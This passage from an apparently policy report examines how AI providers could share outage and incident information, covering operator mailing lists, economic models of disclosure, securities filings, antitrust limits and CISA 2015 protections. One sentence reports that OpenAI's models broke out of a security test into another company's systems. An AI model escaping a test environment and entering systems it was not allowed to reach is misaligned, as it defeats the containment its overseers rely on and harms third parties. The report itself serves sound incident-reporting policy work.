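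*Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* recounts that researchers were already exchanging data privately. Their existing contacts seem to have served as an admission test. The group grew to include more than two dozen companies, along with universities, the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Route Fifty's *Has Conficker spurred a new model for security response?* (2010). A later version of the worm generated more than 50,000 addresses a day, and Network Computing's *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* reports that blocking them meant working with organizations in over 100 countries. The group could do this because it had help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names, and from the registries that run each domain.

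iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group's members considered keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the infected machines their greatest success, and failing to clean those machines their greatest failure. According to the chronology in ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, the worm began using direct connections between infected machines in early 2009, and a new variant became active on some of them that April. Blocking addresses could not stop those connections, so even the group's success was limited. Homeland Security later paid for a public history of the effort, which made much of what members had shared in private available to others.

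### Why rivals are candid with one another

In *The New Cartographers*, Mathew and Cheshire attribute order among networks largely to personal relationships between their administrators. An engineer may also believe a stranger if a trusted colleague vouches for them. *A Distributed Reputation Approach to Cooperative Internet Routing Protection* traces much of this trust to repeated meetings at NANOG and similar gatherings, and adds that a bad reputation is hard for an operator to lose.

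Engineers have a reason to keep confidences, because someone who exploits a rival's admission may get no answer when their own network fails. This threat works best in a group small enough for the news to reach everyone, and it weakens as members become strangers. In the discussion *New c-nsp, j-nsp, a-nsp, etc mailing lists*, Morrow (2025) was thanked for having shared details of attacks in NSP-SEC's early days, trusting that competitors would not abuse them.

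Reputation can also change what companies do. *Peer(ing) Pressure* (Collier and Clayton, 2024) is a study of a campaign against spoofing, which means sending traffic with a forged source address. Commercial incentives had hindered action on spoofing for more than thirty years, but the campaign made real progress by working through the engineering community. This is good evidence that engineers can influence their employers, although fixing a network is easier to justify to management than telling a competitor why it broke.

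### How informal channels break down

The Outages list went down eleven days before Zoom did. "Hard to report an outage to the Outages list when it's dead", Ringsmuth (2025) wrote on NANOG, in a thread titled *Outages List AND NTP Pool down*. The list depended on a server run by a volunteer, Jared Mauch, who had to restore it from a 2023 backup. In *All Outages list management broken?*, vrode (2025) reported that newcomers then could not join. Later in April, the list flooded its members with messages. Mauch (2025) wrote in *outages list badly broken, flooding messages* that its software relied on an outdated version of Python. One reader in that thread offered to host a backup, after hesitating earlier for fear of not having the standing to be accepted.

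The organizers reopened the list on newer software in May. They also separated new reports from discussion, which Woodcock (2025) recommended in *We're Back! Outages mailing is now open!* to people who track outages automatically. Other lists on the old server were still broken at the end of June, when Moock could not get a reply from the server's administrator.

NSP-SEC closed because many members were retiring and nobody had time to run it, according to its January 2025 notice, quoted in Fraizer (2025). Greene (2025), who wrote the notice, later said that most veterans had moved to other, more effective groups. Newcomers without contacts in those groups could apply to a network security group within FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Even after joining a group, some engineers cannot speak freely because they have signed non-disclosure agreements.

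A channel can also fail along with the systems its members are trying to repair. In a 2006 NANOG exchange about the INOC-DBA hotline, Richard Steenbergen objected that it carried calls over the internet, which was the thing most likely to be broken. Morrow (2006), in *Anyone heard of INOC-DBA?*, replied that the hotline was one tool among several. Chat services have the same weakness. The AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted Slack, so a team that coordinated only on Slack could have lost its cloud provider and its way to coordinate at the same time.

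### A channel for AI operators

It is unclear whether engineers who run AI models have a channel like these. The public accounts of 3 September 2026 don't mention one, but they might not mention a closed channel. AI companies' network staff can use the existing lists for DNS and routing faults, which outsiders can often diagnose. Anyone could look up the hold on zoom.us, for example. Faults in model serving are harder for outsiders to diagnose, and only Anthropic could see why particular Claude models were failing. A channel for such faults would depend on providers volunteering what they know, which favors a small vetted group over an open list.

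During an outage, operators would need a way to contact each other that still works if any of their own services or shared cloud suppliers fail. A mailing list on a separate host and phone numbers stored offline would cover most failures, provided someone tests them. Participants in an ICANN discussion, *Zoom outage* (2025), drew much the same lesson from Zoom's failure.

Each company should name duty engineers and give them a shared phone number, since any one person may be asleep or have left the company. The engineers need advance permission to tell competitors that a site is down and roughly how long repairs will take. Otherwise they will wait for the same approvals that delay status pages. Somebody must also keep the contacts current. ccNSO (2015) offers a model for this, setting out how the operators of country domains such as .uk and .de join their shared incident contact list, change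 an entry and leave.

Members should agree before the first outage on when they may repeat each other's messages. A workable default is that they can act on a message inside their own company but need the sender's consent to repeat any of it elsewhere, unless the sender has marked that sentence as safe to pass on. Organizations with formal membership use standard labels for this. Antitrust law is a reason to keep prices and business plans out of the conversation. On 3 September, for example, SpaceXAI could have told other providers that Memphis was down and that Grok's users might turn to them, while asking them not to name its tenants.

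## Why firms hold back what they know

An AI provider that explains a failure takes a risk, while others get most of the benefit. After OpenAI described the bug that undid its repair on 25 July 2026, other providers could check their own deployment systems for the same weakness. OpenAI already knew about the bug and gained little from those checks. Its customers could leave because of the account, and anyone suing the company could quote it.

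*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member organization where firms in one sector exchange warnings and incident details. The survey is old and concerns attacks rather than outages, but firms have much the same incentives to stay silent about outages.

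### When sharing replaces a firm's own spending

Gordon and colleagues modeled two firms that each spend money to reduce the chance of a security breach. Firm 1 chooses its spending, x₁, to minimize its expected cost:

expected cost = P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here P is the probability of a breach, L₁ is the loss a breach would cause, x₂ is the partner's spending, and θ₂ is the fraction of its security knowledge that the partner shares. The firm keeps spending until its last dollar reduces expected losses by one dollar. The same reasoning applies to outages if x₁ stands for spending on reliability.

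In the simplest version, shared knowledge is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 alone, and each shares half of what it knows with the other. Each then spends 6.67 and receives knowledge worth 3.33, so it is as safe as before for a third less money.

Sharing can also make firms safer. In another version, the probability of a breach is 1 ÷ [(x₁ + 1)(θ₂x₂ + 1)]. A firm facing a loss of 100 would spend 9 on its own and have a 10% chance of a breach. If it received knowledge worth 3, it would spend only 4, and its chance of a breach would fall to 5%. But Gordon and colleagues also constructed a case in which a firm cuts its spending so much that its risk rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because its savings exceed the increase in its expected loss. A regulator therefore can't assume that sharing will reduce outages.

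Firms then free-ride in two ways. Each ignores the benefit its spending brings to its partner, so both spend too little. Each also has a reason to stop sharing. In the example where both firms spend 6.67, suppose firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues. Firm 2 now receives nothing and has to spend 10 again, 3.33 more than before. Half of that effort reaches firm 1, which needs to spend only 5 and so saves 1.67. If both stop sharing, both go back to spending 10.

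Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share unless someone changes the incentives. In their model, a firm whose partner stays silent is indifferent between sharing and not sharing, but even a slight disadvantage to disclosure would make it stay silent too. The model omits reputational damage and any benefit a firm gets from its rival's failures, so real competitors have stronger reasons not to share.

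They also describe a remedy that works in theory. The sharing organization charges each member for the others' actual losses and pays that member a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Each member then does best by minimizing the group's total cost. In practice, the organization would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects every member's risk. Among AI providers, it would also have to charge OpenAI for Anthropic's losses when Claude went down.

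### When sharing brings in customers

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing can hurt the firm that does it, because leaked details may drive its customers away. But it also reassures the other firm's customers, who know their supplier is learning from a competitor's experience. The other firm can then raise its price, which lets the first firm charge more too.

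Under these assumptions, sharing and investment reinforce each other, so when one firm shares or invests more, the other does more of both. Larger firms share more because they benefit across more sales. Firms with similar products also share more, because they gain the most from avoiding a price war. This last result contradicts the common expectation that the closest competitors share the least.

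This result holds only if sharing reassures customers overall. If sharing made them more anxious, neither firm would share anything. Free-riding can also return when shared knowledge lowers the cost of each sale, because a rival with lower costs can cut its prices. AI providers may be close to this case. Every request uses computing power, so advice that lets a rival run safely with fewer spare machines lowers the rival's cost per answer. Neither team tested its model on data, and which model fits better depends largely on whether customers reward a provider for taking part in sharing.

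### A group of five

Firms that deal with each other year after year can punish a firm that stays silent. Suppose five members each have one failure a year. A member that discloses its failure loses 3, and each of the others gains 2. If everyone shares, each member gains 8 from the other four and loses 3, for a net gain of 5. A member that stays silent while the others share has a net gain of 8.

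If the group expels a silent member after one year, that member gets 8 once and nothing afterward, while a member that shares gets 5 every year. The yearly discount factor, d, is the value today of a benefit of 1 a year from now. The yearly 5s are worth 5 ÷ (1 − d) today, which is at least 8 when d is at least 0.375. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a d of about 0.91, so it would share.

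The result is less secure in a smaller group or one that takes longer to notice silence:

| Members | Yearly net if all share | Yearly net for one silent member | Lowest d if expelled after one year | Lowest d if expelled after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | Sharing never pays | Sharing never pays |

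Only a few companies run the leading AI models, so the lower rows are more realistic. These companies also differ in size. A provider with many more customers may lose more by admitting a failure, and if disclosure costs it 8 or more, it gains nothing from membership even when everyone else shares. If the members are rivals and each of the other four uses a disclosure to win business worth 1 from the discloser, the cost rises from 3 to 7, and d must be at least 0.875.

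The threat of expulsion also works only if the group can tell when a member is withholding information, which is hard when the member leaves something out of its explanation of a failure or doesn't report a near miss. An expelled member can still read whatever the others publish, so it loses only what they share in private.

AI services fail far more often than once a year, and this difference works in the group's favor. Members that exchange reports of failures every month could notice within weeks that a member isn't sharing, and even an impatient firm values a benefit a month away nearly as much as an immediate one.

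### What listed companies tell investors

US securities filings partly show how much companies disclose when the decision is largely theirs. Listed companies must tell investors about matters a reasonable investor would consider important, but managers first judge what meets that standard. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often incidents already known to the public appeared in these filings.

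The researchers began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. They could match 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each of these, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure. Four incidents, or 1.3%, were identifiable in the filings. Three more appeared only through a related lawsuit or investigation. For 278, the company discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, and for 22 they found nothing related. Only 84 of those 278 general passages matched both the technology and the harm.

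The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-assisted home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company.

The count seems sound. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no disclosures they had missed. On review, they moved one of the three legal cases into the specific group, raising that group's total from four to five. Excluding the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining incidents still had neither a specific nor a legal disclosure.

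But the result does not prove that firms concealed incidents. Many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, and the search did not cover company websites, so it would have missed a detailed post-mortem on a company's blog. The sample also leaves out 243 incidents at private companies and any that the media did not report. Two of its largest groups were misinformation or harmful content and mistakes by generative AI, so the study provides little evidence about outages.

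*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied a looser test to 1,901 incidents. An incident passed if the company had mentioned the same type of risk before the incident or in its next filing, or had reported the incident itself. Half passed. The rate was 67% for system failures, in which AI breaks, makes errors or comes under attack, but only 2% for harms to society such as disinformation. This fits the idea that companies warn investors about failures that could cost them money, although the study did not measure those costs. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The two studies draw partly on the same database, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it looks.

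### When silence is reasonable

Early explanations are often wrong. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack during its November 2025 outage. If the company had announced that theory, other networks might have wasted time looking for an attacker. Required disclosures can also mislead, by becoming routine. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues review, companies' warnings about cybersecurity were once a useful sign of later breaches. They became less useful after US regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include them regardless of their exposure.

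Shared details can also reach the wrong people. Gal-Or and Ghose report that a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a US center for reporting security problems, and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. In 2003 another company cut its ties with CERT, claiming that the center had passed its reports to potential competitors. A post-mortem that describes how to overload a login system could be just as useful to an attacker until the provider fixes the weakness. This risk is a good reason to delay some details or limit who sees them, but not to withhold them permanently.

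A firm that discloses its failures may also look less reliable than rivals that disclose less, as can happen with status pages, but disclosure does not always hurt the firm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Companies also sometimes disclose more than they must. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report to the EU that the law may not have required.

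When a company stays silent about a failure, others can lose the chance to find similar ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into another AI company's systems. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), AI developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

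### Four ways to change the incentives

Reciprocity is the easiest remedy to set up, because members need only agree to withhold information from anyone who does not contribute. It works best when the group has valuable information that outsiders can't get elsewhere, such as an early estimate of how long an outage will last. It will not persuade a provider to share if the provider loses more by disclosing than it gains from the other members' information.

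Anonymity reduces the cost of disclosure. Legal shields can also reduce the part that comes from lawsuits. If hiding the name lowers the cost in the five-member example from 3 to 1, a firm does better by sharing whenever d is at least 0.125. But members can't expel a silent firm if they don't know who has reported, so a trusted organizer has to keep the names. Anonymity is also hard to maintain for large outages. Anyone who read that a model began failing at 6:23 a.m. on 3 September could tell it was Claude. Anonymity suits near misses better because outsiders have no public record to compare them with.

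Mandates can reach firms that would never volunteer information. In the example, silence saves a member 3, so a regulator with a one-in-five chance of detecting it would need a penalty above 15. Some evidence suggests that required disclosure can change behavior. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, although injuries are easier to define and count than AI failures. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want the US securities regulator to list "major service outages" and the loss of access to another company's model among the AI incidents that matter to investors. Such guidance would cover only companies that file with the regulator. Reports to an authority help other providers only if someone passes on the lessons, and GovAI's *Improving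 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules do not require developers to share them routinely across the industry.

A large customer can refuse to sign a contract unless the provider promises a post-mortem by a fixed date, with the cause and the name of any supplier involved. Small customers rarely have that leverage, so the contract should allow the large customer to share the post-mortem with them or with a sharing organization. The provider needs the same right in its contracts with its own suppliers, or it may have to leave out the supplier's name. If a customer receives a credit only when the provider admits to an outage, the provider has a reason to stay silent, so a late or missing post-mortem should cost the provider more than an honest one.

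## Sharing among competitors without breaking antitrust law

Antitrust law bans agreements that restrain competition, and companies sometimes cite it as a reason not to tell rivals about their failures. But competitors often have the most to learn from a failure. Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Release Policy Statement on Antitrust Implications of Information Sharing* notes that in cybersecurity, the most useful exchanges are often between companies in the same industry.

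### When an exchange is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the main US law on agreements between competitors. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever their justification or effect. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing competition under the agreement with what it would have been without it.

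An exchange of prices between rivals is evidence of a *per se* violation if it helps carry out a price-fixing deal. When rivals only exchange information, courts weigh the effects, and the companies can lose even if they never agreed on what to charge. *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) involved plasterboard makers that checked with one another on the prices they were offering customers. The Supreme Court wrote that such exchanges do not "invariably have anticompetitive effects" and can even make a market more competitive.

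The risk is greater in a market with few sellers, because each can more easily predict and match what the others do. It also depends on what data they share. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US antitrust law, said in guidelines issued in 2000 that they worry most about data on prices, output, costs and strategy. They are more concerned about data on current operations and future plans than about past data, and they also consider how detailed the information is.

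Competitors that tell each other about their spare computing capacity can harm customers without making any agreement. Suppose an AI provider sells 100 units of computing a day at a price of 10. Each unit costs it 6, so its daily profit is 400. If it charged 11 while its rivals had spare capacity, it would lose 30 units of business and its profit would fall to 350. If its rivals were full, it would lose only 5 units and its profit would rise to 475. If the provider thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rivals are full, its expected profit at the higher price is about 381, so it keeps the price at 10. But if its rivals tell it whenever they are full, it can raise the price on only those days.

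The European Union is stricter about the most sensitive data. Its treaty bans "concerted practices" between competitors as well as agreements. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, exchanging future prices or planned output can be a restriction "by object", so the authorities need not prove that it had any effect. A single conversation can break the rules, and the authorities presume that a company that only listened used what it heard, unless it openly objected or reported the exchange. An engineer who hears a rival's launch date on an outage call should therefore object, leave the call and tell the company's lawyers. Sharing purely technical facts about a fault is much less likely to raise antitrust concerns in either jurisdiction.

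### Official reassurance

In their 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said they would consider the purpose of an exchange, the kind of information shared and the likely effect on competition. Technical warnings, such as a virus's digital fingerprint or the address an attack is coming from, help competitors defend themselves and reveal nothing about prices. The agencies concluded that properly designed sharing of such warnings should not raise antitrust concerns, unless companies use it as cover for something else.

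The agencies were writing about cyber threats, but most AI outages have other causes. The definition of a threat they cited includes actions that may impair a system's availability, which could arguably cover a faulty configuration update, but all their examples are attacks.

A footnote in the statement contains a closer precedent. In 1998 the Justice Department reviewed two plans for companies to exchange ways to fix the Year 2000 problem, a flaw that would make older software misread dates after 1999. Like a routing error, the problem was a technical fault with no attacker. The department did not object to the exchanges, but it warned participants not to use them to share prices, divide up business or agree not to deal with certain suppliers.

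Both reviews followed a procedure that is still available. A group describes its plan to the Justice Department, which replies with a "business review letter" saying whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers a similar advisory opinion.

An October 2000 letter from the Justice Department is a useful model for an AI group. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit serving the energy industry, wanted companies to exchange security practices and details of weaknesses, and perhaps later real-time information about attacks. It promised that participants would not discuss equipment prices or recommend vendors. The department concluded that the institute's bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future products should be enough to prevent harm to competition, and added that cheaper security could benefit consumers.

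These reassurances have limits. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014), a law firm's client note, welcomed the statement as clarity about the laws "those agencies enforce", but customers can sue under the same laws regardless of an agency's opinion. A business review letter describes only the department's present intentions and applies only to the plan the department reviewed.

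The guidance is also changing. The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. They do not appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement, but much of its reasoning is quoted from those guidelines. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were working on new guidelines in July 2026. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, has asked them for more certainty about joint AI safety testing and some kinds of information sharing. AI providers could ask the agencies to include a sentence on technical outage reports in the new guidelines.

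The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) offers firmer protection because it changes the law itself. Its antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange signs of an attack and defensive measures, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption does not cover fixing prices, dividing markets, organizing boycotts, or exchanging prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

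However, a threat under the act must involve an unauthorized effort to harm a system. The exemption would cover warnings about a flood of hostile traffic but not a report about OpenAI's routing error. A company may not know at first whether an attack or an error caused its outage. During Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, a conversation could have begun under the exemption and continued after it no longer applied. The act also has an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse in October 2025 before renewing it, so a group should check that it is in force.

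### What an AI provider can share

The table applies the agencies' reasoning to seven facts that might come up during an outage or in a post-mortem. The rankings are judgments, because neither agency has issued a list for AI providers.

| Information | Antitrust risk | How to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Very low | Immediately |
| Error type | Very low | Immediately, as a technical description |
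| Failed component | Low | Immediately, leaving out unreleased products |
| Supplier's name | Low to moderate | As a fact about the failure, without contract terms or advice to avoid the supplier |
| Spare capacity | High | Not directly between competitors |
| Prices | Very high | Never |
| Release dates | Very high | Never before the public announcement |

Customers can see when a service fails and what error it returns, so these facts give a competitor almost no commercial advantage. The name of the failed component is usually a technical detail as well, but it could reveal an unannounced product. If an unreleased model overloaded a shared database, the company can report the overload without mentioning the model.

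The risk in naming a supplier comes from what competitors do next. Each can decide on its own to stop using the supplier, but an agreement to leave together could be an illegal boycott. Competitors should also not discuss what they pay the supplier, since this reveals their costs.

Spare capacity is the hardest case because operators have a good reason to want the information. When Claude and Grok failed on 3 September 2026, knowing whether other services could take their users would have helped. But capacity limits how much a provider can sell, and the numerical example shows how a rival could use that information to set prices.

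A one-way warning from the company having the outage avoids most of this problem, because the others can prepare without revealing their spare capacity. The company can share the percentage of its requests that are failing but should not share its total number of requests, which would reveal its output. Each provider should then decide for itself whether to limit its customers' use, because a joint decision could look like an agreement to restrict output.

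The ban on discussing prices covers discounts and the credits companies owe customers after an outage. If providers agreed on how generous those credits should be, they would be agreeing on part of the price. Release dates are competitively sensitive because a provider could delay its own launch if it knew a rival's was months away. If a launch causes an outage, the provider can wait until the product is public before explaining the connection.

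### Safeguards that fit the speed of an outage

When competitors meet, their lawyers usually want to approve the agenda and attend. They can do this for a monthly review of post-mortems, but not for a call at 6:30 in the morning when a data center has failed. For emergencies, lawyers can approve a list of permitted topics in advance, train the duty engineers and read the log afterward. The group should keep sales and pricing staff off the channel. It should also put its purpose in writing, along with a rule that each member makes its own commercial decisions.

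For sensitive figures, members can send their data to a neutral collector that publishes only combined or delayed results. In 1996 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission issued conditions for surveys of prices and pay in health care, and they later noted that others had applied these conditions outside that industry. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the conditions in 2023, so meeting them no longer guarantees legal safety, but they are still a useful example of a cautious design.

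There are probably too few leading AI providers for combined figures to hide much about each one. Suppose three of them report a combined spare capacity of 100. A provider that contributed 40 knows the other two have 60 between them. If one of those two has publicly said it has 25, the first provider can work out that the third has 35. In a group this small, waiting longer to share the figures protects them more than combining them does.

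However, delay and averaging would make a technical warning useless. An operator cannot act on a three-month-old notice that a region has failed, or on an average start time. A group should delay and average only the commercially sensitive fields and share the rest immediately.

### The dispute over slowing AI development

Antitrust became a prominent issue for AI companies in September 2026 because of a much more ambitious kind of cooperation, a joint slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow its progress together for the sake of safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company did not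 need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want three times their damages and a court order to stop the conduct. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

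Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and that they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. If courts accept that argument, companies may become more reluctant to ask whether a plan is legal.

The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to hold back products, which is very different from telling a rival that a network link has failed. A provider that shares a fault report can still compete as hard as before. But the same lawyers could search an outage group's messages for signs of coordination, and an engineer's suggestion that everyone postpone launches until services are stable would greatly help their case.

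US officials responded coolly to the idea of a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Another senior US official was more open and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

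Some critics of an antitrust waiver still see room for cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse but proposes a structure for safety talks. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about coordinating the rollout of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help, and several suggested business review letters. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not publish a count of the answers, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

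One respondent noted that in a 1978 case about professional engineers, the Supreme Court refused to let an industry defend a restraint on competition by arguing that it made the public safer. A group that shares information about outages should therefore not rely on safety alone to justify itself. It can argue that learning from failures makes each member's service more reliable and cheaper to run, benefits that antitrust law recognizes.

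### A barrier or an excuse?

Antitrust law is a real barrier to exchanging information about spare capacity, prices and release dates, but it mainly creates uncertainty about sharing technical facts about a failure. The Justice Department raised no objection to the Year 2000 exchanges or the energy institute's plan, and the agencies' reasoning in 2014 applies to any industry. The agencies noted that the department had reviewed only one cybersecurity sharing arrangement by then. Companies that felt seriously constrained would probably have requested more reviews, although some may have dropped their plans without asking.

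*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter AI companies from cooperating, including by exchanging information about incidents and near misses, even if their fears are unfounded. It notes that Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination in 2024. A company can spend heavily on defending a lawsuit even if it wins, and a lawyer who advises against sharing will rarely be blamed for an outage that sharing could have prevented.

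When antitrust law deters competitors from sharing information about AI failures, they lose access to valuable information. The industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and citing antitrust law sounds more respectable than admitting they fear losing customers. A regulator or large customer can test whether antitrust is the real concern by asking which specific facts the company's lawyers consider risky and whether the company has requested a business review letter. If a provider won't share even the start time and type of an error, it probably has a reason other than antitrust.

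## Legal protection for firms that disclose failures

Explaining a failure can create legal risks for a company beyond antitrust. Customers may sue over what it disclosed, or use its account as evidence that it was careless. A regulator may build a case on the same account. If the company gives a copy to a government agency, a journalist or competitor may obtain it under a freedom-of-information law. The company may also lose legal privilege, which lets it keep its lawyers' advice and its preparations for a lawsuit out of court.

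US law addresses most of these fears, but mainly for information about cyberattacks. The main statute, CISA 2015, offers other protections besides its antitrust exemption. The most detailed official explanation is *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. It does not have the force of law, so a court could read the act differently.

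### What CISA 2015 shields

The act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" features of an attack or a security weakness. Examples include the source of hostile traffic, malicious software and the harm an attack caused. A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or weakness. A company may share either kind only for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting systems or data from such a threat or weakness. It must also guard what it receives against unauthorized access and respect any lawful limits the sender puts on its use.

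The protections depend on who receives the information:

| What the company fears | Sharing with another company | Sharing with the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss it | The same, if the company uses a route the act lists |
| Use by regulators | No protection unless the recipient passes the information to the government under the act | Regulators can't use it in an enforcement action, though it may inform new cybersecurity rules |
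| Release under freedom-of-information law | No protection unless the recipient passes it to the government under the act | Exempt from federal and state disclosure laws |
| Loss of legal privilege | No protection listed | Sharing does not waive privilege or trade secret protection |

The protection against lawsuits applies only to sharing information about a failure. Suppose attackers flood ChatGPT's login page, and OpenAI sends other providers the IP addresses the traffic came from. If a user sues, claiming that sharing the addresses broke a state privacy law, the court should dismiss the case. But a customer who lost money because ChatGPT was down can still sue over the outage.

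Companies could wrongly assume that the act preserves privilege when they share information with each other. Morrison Foerster's article *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* describes the act as letting competitors exchange intelligence without waiving privilege, but the clause that DHS and DOJ quote applies only to information given to the federal government. A provider that sends a rival its lawyers' analysis of an outage may therefore be unable to keep that analysis out of court.

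The shield against lawsuits also depends on how a company shares information with the government. A company can get it by using the Department of Homeland Security's automated system, by sending a web form or email to the agency CISA, or by talking to its own federal regulator about a threat. If it goes straight to the FBI, it keeps the other protections but generally not this one. If it first sends the threat indicator through Homeland Security, the shield can also cover follow-up conversations with the FBI.

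Companies can use an ISAC in the same way. If the ISAC breaks the act's rules when it forwards a member's information, only the ISAC loses its protection. The act also creates no duty to act on a warning, which should reassure companies that worry about receiving more alerts than their staff can handle.

### What a company must remove

Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information not directly related to the threat and remove any that it knows is about a specific person or identifies one. For example, the company can usually share a phishing email's sender address and malicious link, but it usually has to remove the recipients' names. A company that knowingly leaves such details in loses the act's protections for that exchange.

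AI providers need to take particular care because people put medical, financial and work details into their prompts. If an attacker found a string of text that crashed a model, the provider could share the string, but it should leave out the rest of the conversation and any innocent user's name. It should also not send a whole day's logs, because the act protects only indicators and defensive measures, and bulk logs would probably contain a lot of other data.

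A company may name another organization affected by an attack if the name helps the recipient protect itself. DHS and DOJ give the example of telling a software supplier's customers that attackers have tampered with the supplier's product. They consider wide publication of a victim's name harder to justify. A competitor that spreads the name to sell its own product gets no protection.

### Does the act cover an ordinary outage?

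The act's antitrust exemption does not cover an ordinary routing error, and its other protections probably don't either, because they depend on the same definition of a threat. An indicator must describe a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability, and the act defines a threat as an action that could lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its information. "Effort" suggests that someone is trying to cause the harm, and "unauthorized" is a poor description of engineers changing their own company's systems. The definition therefore does not fit most accidents, even though it seems to include outages by listing availability among the things such an effort might harm.

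The act's history supports this reading. Citing a Senate report, DHS and DOJ say that the definition excludes authorized activities, such as "extensive use of bandwidth that may incidentally cause adverse ...". The overload theory of what happened on 3 September 2026 closely matches that example. Customers who left Claude and Grok for ChatGPT were authorized to use it, even if their combined traffic brought it down.

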